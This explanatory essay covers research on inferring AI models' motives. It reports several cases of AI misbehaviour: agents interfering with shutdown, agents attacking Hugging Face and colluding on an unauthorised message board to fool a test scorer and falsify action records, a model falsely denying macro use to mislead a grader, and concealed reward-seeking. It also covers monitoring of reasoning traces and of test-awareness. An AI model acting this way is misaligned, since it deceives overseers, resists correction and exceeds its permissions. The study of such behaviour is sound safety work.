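| The judge checks proofs instead of trusting the author | Still reports the flaw | Starts reporting the flaw | Still praises the proof |
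| The judge sees the model's working as well as its verdict | Works as before | Takes more care over the working | Works as before |
| The author will lose her job if the proof is wrong | Checks more carefully | Changes little, unless approval depends on it | Changes little |

Testing a model under two conditions can separate hypotheses that one answer can't. If the model praises the proof to a trusting judge, the approval reading and the habit explain this equally well. Suppose it also reports the flaw to a judge who checks. The approval reading predicts both verdicts, while the informing reading and the habit each predict only one. If a verdict has a probability of 0.95 under a hypothesis that predicts it and 0.05 under one that doesn't, the pair has a probability of 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, under the approval reading and 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.05, under each rival. The pair therefore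 favours the approval reading over each rival by 19 to 1. The experiment in which two copies of o3 were taught opposite things about their grader used this kind of contrast.

A tester who changes the judge can accidentally change the model's evidence too, because an expert's doubts, like a user's, may be a good reason to reconsider. The tester can avoid this by giving the judge a preference unrelated to the truth, for instance by telling the model that the judge marks from an answer key with a known misprint. A model that is trying to answer truthfully has no reason to repeat the misprint.

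It is harder to stop a judge's preferences from looking like instructions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, and it always gave one. When the standing instructions included a formula that rewarded even numbers, it almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The model may have been pursuing reward at the user's expense, or it may have taken the formula as a sign that its developer wanted even numbers, since developers write the standing instructions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also note that the behaviour on this prompt is brittle.

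### The dispute over shutdown

In 2025, researchers disagreed about a more alarming result with the same ambiguity. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models simple problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, the models learned that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Some of them interfered with the shutdown mechanism, sometimes even when their instructions were to allow the shutdown. One interpretation was that the models wanted to preserve themselves.

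Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the instructions were unclear. The models had been told to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, but not which mattered more. When the researchers repeated the experiment with an added instruction that allowing the shutdown took priority, the models they tested complied. Models' reasoning traces also suggested that they saw the shutdown as an obstacle to the task.

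A desire to follow instructions predicts this change, but a strong desire to survive doesn't, because shutdown was just as final under the clearer instruction. The result doesn't rule out a weak desire to survive that a clear order overrides.

Palisade then tested more models with more wordings. Clearer and more emphatic instructions usually reduced the interference, but some models still interfered after explicit instructions not to, so ambiguity about priorities can't fully explain their behaviour. Resistance also became more common when the prompt said that the model would never run again. This fits self-preservation, but it also fits a model that continues the story as such stories usually go. Surprisingly, models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the developer's standing instructions than in the user's message. The instruction's position makes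 no difference to a model's survival, so this pattern suggests that the way models weigh instructions also affected the results.

A model whose goal is to finish its task would resist shutdown whether or not it also had the goal of surviving. To separate these motives, a tester could let the model finish all the problems before announcing the shutdown. A model whose only goal is to solve the problems should then not resist. In another version, the computer could delete the remaining problems while the model keeps running, which would threaten the task but not the model.

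### From one offence to a list of priorities

In work they call model incrimination, some researchers take one act of misbehaviour at a time and look for evidence of motive that would incriminate or exonerate the model. Suppose an agent deletes a log that records one of its own mistakes. It may have wanted to hide the mistake or to free up disk space. The researchers could rerun the agent many times from just before the deletion, with the mistake in the log in half the runs and removed from it in the other half. If the agent wanted to hide the mistake, it should delete the log more often when the mistake is there. Equal deletion rates would suggest that it wasn't being deceptive. Studying a single act means the researchers don't have to map everything the model wants, which quickly becomes messy.

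Inverse constitution learning is a more ambitious proposal. Some developers write a "constitution" that sets out the values a model should have and which should take priority, and use it in training. Researchers would instead study a model's behaviour, explanations and internal states, then write the constitution it seems to follow, much as inverse reinforcement learning infers rewards from behaviour.

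Utilities fitted to a model's choices put outcomes on one scale, whereas a constitution can also specify when one priority gives way to another. For example, a model might help with any request until the risk of harm passes a certain point. An inferred constitution should predict where that point lies in untested cases. Supporters of this approach think even one layer of this hierarchy of priorities would be useful.

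The behavioural selection model implies that models with different motives can do equally well in the same training, so we can't learn a model's motives just by reading the constitution its developer used. A constitution inferred from the model's behaviour has the same problem, because "tell users the truth" and "say what careful raters will approve of" lead to the same replies in most conversations. Researchers would have to look for cases in which the two conflict. They would also have to discard behaviour that reveals no motive, such as replies to meaningless strings of characters that happen to defeat a model's safeguards.

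The result may also be hard to express in English. A list of an author's favourite words and sentence patterns would leave out much of her style, because it would show little of how they work together. A model's sycophancy might similarly depend on a combination of approval-seeking, obedience and uncertainty that no short rule can describe. Inverse constitution learning is still mostly a plan. Researchers have measured many trade-offs between values, but have seldom combined those measurements with experiments on a model's internal states.

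### The motives behind a real attack

In July 2026, agents built by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research tried to work out why in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning traces. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files that roughly 1,200 agents had sent each other on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of those agents joined the attack.

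The agents more likely continued in order to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it, than to steal the answers. They had already found a way to produce the answers, so they had little reason to continue if that was all they wanted. But many were confident that their own task was impossible to solve in the intended way, and they had concluded from a paper about the test that the scorer would inspect the record of their actions and fail any agent that had obtained its answer improperly.

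Wijk and colleagues had an AI model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label the reasons each agent gave. An agent could receive several labels.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
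| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the AI model had to choose a main motive for each agent, it chose understanding the scorer for about 60% of agents and finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues consider the two hard to separate, since an agent might want the records to learn about the scorer.

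The agents' belief about the scorer was false. OpenAI hadn't set up any check of how the agents obtained their answers, so they could have got full marks by submitting the answers they had. An observer who assumed the agents knew this would have found their behaviour baffling, or invented a stranger motive to explain it. The traces showed the mistaken belief, which explained the behaviour.

One leading agent hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the program it had to attack. After other agents searched and found no connection, it seemed to lose interest, as we would expect if attacking Hugging Face was only a means to its goal. But its transcript ended soon afterwards, so it may just have run out of budget.

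The agents' generosity to each other is harder to explain by a desire for high scores. They shared discoveries that did nothing for their own tasks, and some volunteered for experiments that were likely to make them fail. Many of the volunteers believed they had already ruined their own chances, so they had little to lose. One agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated, but agreed after reasoning that it had almost no chance of succeeding anyway. Another abandoned a risky experiment to protect its score. So the agents seem to have cared about both their own results and the group's. Alternatively, they may have treated messages from other agents as instructions. An OpenAI researcher said their training had included some collaboration, but investigating that training was outside the study's scope.

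Unclear instructions don't excuse the attack, because the agents often wrote that it was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back from particular steps on ethical grounds, and one refused to take part, but such concerns rarely changed what the agents did.

Wijk and colleagues say their conclusions are uncertain, and they are less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can examine by hand. The transcripts were too long for them to read in full, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had supplied about 5% of the agents in the attack. It made mistakes, tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and might have misled the researchers without their noticing. They also had no time to check the table's labels in detail.

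The evidence is also purely observational. A tester could rerun the episode in isolation and tell half of the agents that nobody will inspect their actions. Agents whose only goal was to get past the scorer should submit their answers and stop, while agents whose goals included access or teamwork might continue. Wijk and colleagues couldn't run the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it.

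### Reasoning traces and self-reports

The case for the scorer motive depends heavily on what the agents wrote to themselves. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Mikulik et al., 2025) recommends that developers monitor reasoning traces for the intent to misbehave, but warns that this method misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile. It also urges developers to consider how their decisions affect the traces, since later training could make them less informative.

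A trace that mentions a bad motive is usually better evidence than one that doesn't. Suppose models that aim to inform never write about winning approval, and models that seek approval mention it in 60% of their traces. A trace that doesn't mention approval then favours the hypothesis that the model aims to inform by 1 ÷ 0.4, or 2.5 to 1. If approval-seeking models mention it in only 10% of their traces, the ratio falls to 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.1 to 1. Even a confession has to be interpreted with some care, because models can write stock motives into a character's thoughts, as Claude Opus 4 did with the paperclips.

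The agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to falsify the record of their actions but showed no interest in disguising their reasoning, even though a scorer with full access would have seen the reasoning too. Wijk and colleagues aren't sure why, but suggest that the agents may have learned not to worry about this because OpenAI tries to avoid training on reasoning traces. If developers penalised incriminating traces, models would write their traces for a judge, as they do other outputs.

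Models are also getting better at solving problems without writing down their reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could do this with mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about six minutes for the previous best model tested. Recent models are also better at leaving out specified parts of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. These tests measure what models can do on request, and AISI has no figures on how often they do it in normal use. But a model with this ability can probably also work out what its judge would like to hear without writing that reasoning down.

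We could also ask the model why it did something, but the training that shaped its behaviour may have shaped its answer too. A model that wants approval, for example, has an obvious reason to say that it wants to help. Even a sincere model can be wrong about itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that if we ask a model afterwards whether a conversation was a test, it can reread the conversation and notice clues it missed at the time. Its answer may then differ from what it believed when it acted.

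Self-reports are more useful when a researcher can check them. Suppose a model says it would report a flaw no matter who was judging. A researcher can test this claim with the two-judge experiment. If the model's claims about itself predict such results better than the guesses of another model that has seen the same conversations, the first model probably has some information about its own motives that an outsider lacks.

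### Searching for a planted objective

Lewis's physical facts about Karl covered his inner parts. Researchers can likewise examine a model's activations, the numbers that the network computes as it processes a text, but it is hard to work out what those numbers represent.

Methods for inferring a model's motives are easier to judge on a model whose motive is already known. In 2025, Samuel Marks and other researchers, mostly at Anthropic, built such a model from Claude Haiku 3.5. They first trained it on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which described 52 biases shared by reward models, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate. Then they trained it to exploit 47 of the biases in its replies and to conceal that it was doing so. The model also exploited the other five, which it had only read about. A general aim of doing whatever reward models score highly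 would explain this, but 47 separate habits wouldn't.

Four teams then tried to discover what was wrong with the model. Three succeeded by conversing with it, searching its training data and examining the network. The fourth could only converse with the model, and it failed because it found many oddities in the model's behaviour but not what connected them. The comparison is only suggestive, because the teams differed in skill as well as access. The successful teams could also find the invented documents in the training data, and an outside auditor of a commercial model would rarely have such data.

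### Translating activations into language

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to this model with a new way of reading activations. It uses two networks, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

1. A verbaliser receives an activation, *h*, and writes a short description of it, *z*.
2. A reconstructor receives only the description and tries to work out the original activation.
3. Training adjusts both to reduce the average of ‖*h* − reconstruction(*z*)‖², the squared distance between the original activation and the reconstructed one.

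The researchers measure success by the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction captures, where 0 means no better than guessing the average activation and 1 means a perfect copy. The scores were 0.6 to 0.8. The training doesn't reward descriptions for being true or even readable. To keep them readable, the researchers first taught the verbaliser to summarise text and then penalised it for drifting too far from normal language.

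An AI agent used the descriptions to look for the root cause of the planted misbehaviour. It could succeed without access to the training data. Typically, it noticed chocolate in a recipe, read the descriptions for that reply and found references to known biases of reward models. A rival method, which breaks activations down into a fixed list of features, revealed individual biases but not the idea that linked them. The new descriptions helped the agent see what the biases had in common, but didn't help it find more of them.

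The verbaliser, however, started as a copy of the planted model, so it had also absorbed the fictional study and could have drawn on that knowledge when describing an activation. The descriptions are therefore good evidence that the model knew about the biases, but weaker evidence that this knowledge made it add the chocolate. That causal link matters because, as Davidson argued, a reason explains an action only if it caused it.

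The experiment with odd and even numbers came closer to testing what caused the model's answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" throughout the description of one activation in the prompt. They converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference between them to the model's own activation at that point. Opus 4.6 then gave odd numbers much more often, and more often than after a random change. So the network's representation of the reward affected its answer. We can't tell from this result whether the model wanted the reward or took it as a sign of its developer's wishes.

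Descriptions can provide evidence that a model intended to deceive, or that it didn't. During training, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros (shortcuts that run a stored series of commands) in a task. It used one anyway and added a line stating that it hadn't. Its written output didn't explain why, but the descriptions mentioned a grader and presented the line as a way to mislead it. In another case, researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 instead of 491. Opus 4.6 used it and reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions referred to deception, but only when the model gave its answer. A separate analysis found that the model had already worked out 491 and relied on that more than on the calculator. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that it noticed the mismatch but had not planned to deceive anyone.

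All of these readings need checking, because the verbaliser often makes things up. Given a text about Korean historical records, it named a source that the text never mentions. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring words were more likely to be true. The researchers could measure accuracy only for claims about the text, because nobody has an independent record of a model's motives to compare with the descriptions.

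The method can also detect suspicions that a model doesn't state. One test gives Opus 4.6 the chance to blackmail an engineer who is having an affair and is about to replace it. In one run it didn't blackmail him, and its reasoning never mentioned a test, but a description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted it as showing suspicion if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned a test. By this measure, more than 5% of transcripts showed suspicion in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never voiced any suspicion. The rate was 4% for ordinary coding sessions, and both sessions that showed suspicion were about designing tests.

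Measured suspicion rose when the researchers strengthened the network's representation of being tested and fell when they weakened it. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound more realistic, measured suspicion fell or stayed the same in each. These results suggest the measure tracks real suspicion, but it doesn't show how strong the suspicion is. In the blackmail test, it even missed suspicions the model had written down, because the 50 samples covered so little of each long reply.

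### Tying internal findings to behaviour

Friedman and Duede argue that we can learn little about a system's beliefs and desires from its internals until we know how it behaves in a wide range of circumstances. They borrow a comparison from neuroscience, that nobody would discover flight by studying a single ostrich feather. We have to see birds fly before we can ask what their feathers contribute.

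Their first worry is that the labels used to train a classifier may match more than one property. To find out whether a model represents truth, researchers often train a small classifier, or probe, to tell true statements from false ones using the model's activations. But true statements also tend to be reasonable, and experts tend to believe them, so a successful probe may be detecting one of those properties instead. One early probe worked on affirmative sentences but failed on negated ones. A probe for expected approval would face the same difficulty, because replies that people approve of also tend to be polite, fluent and agreeable.

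Even a perfect probe might not distinguish a belief from what the philosopher Michael Bratman calls acceptance. To accept something is to treat it as settled when deciding how to act, whether or not one believes it. A lawyer may accept that her client is innocent while she prepares the defence, and a chatbot may accept that a proof is correct while it helps someone write it up. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same from one situation to another, whereas acceptance varies with what is at stake. Researchers can tell them apart by varying the evidence and the stakes separately and observing what the system does. A probe on a fixed set of sentences doesn't test this.

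*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* suggests varying the model's training and standing instructions, the type of prompt, the tools available, and how much earlier conversation the model can see. Earlier conversation can matter a great deal. In one experiment that Friedman and Duede describe, models stated a view and made a related choice, then read or debated about the topic. Both their stated views and their choices often shifted. An auditor who tests a model only at the start of a conversation might therefore identify a motive that no longer guides it later.

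Friedman and Duede claim only that looking inside a model contributes less than many researchers assume, not that it is useless. Their argument is strongest against probes that nobody has tested outside the examples used to build them. It is weaker against the work on suspicion, where the researchers changed the model's circumstances and checked that the internal measure moved as expected. Varying the circumstances also stops helping if a model recognises every test and behaves well in all of them. More tests of the same kind will then keep giving a likelihood ratio close to 1, and an internal sign of suspicion may be the only warning that the tests are uninformative.

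An experiment on the proof reviewer could combine the two approaches. Researchers would look for the activations that represent the judge as someone who won't check, and edit them to represent someone who will, without changing the prompt. If the reviewer has a habit of praising proofs, or sincerely believes that this one is correct, the edit should not change its verdict. If it has been saying what it expects the judge to like, it should start to report the flaw.
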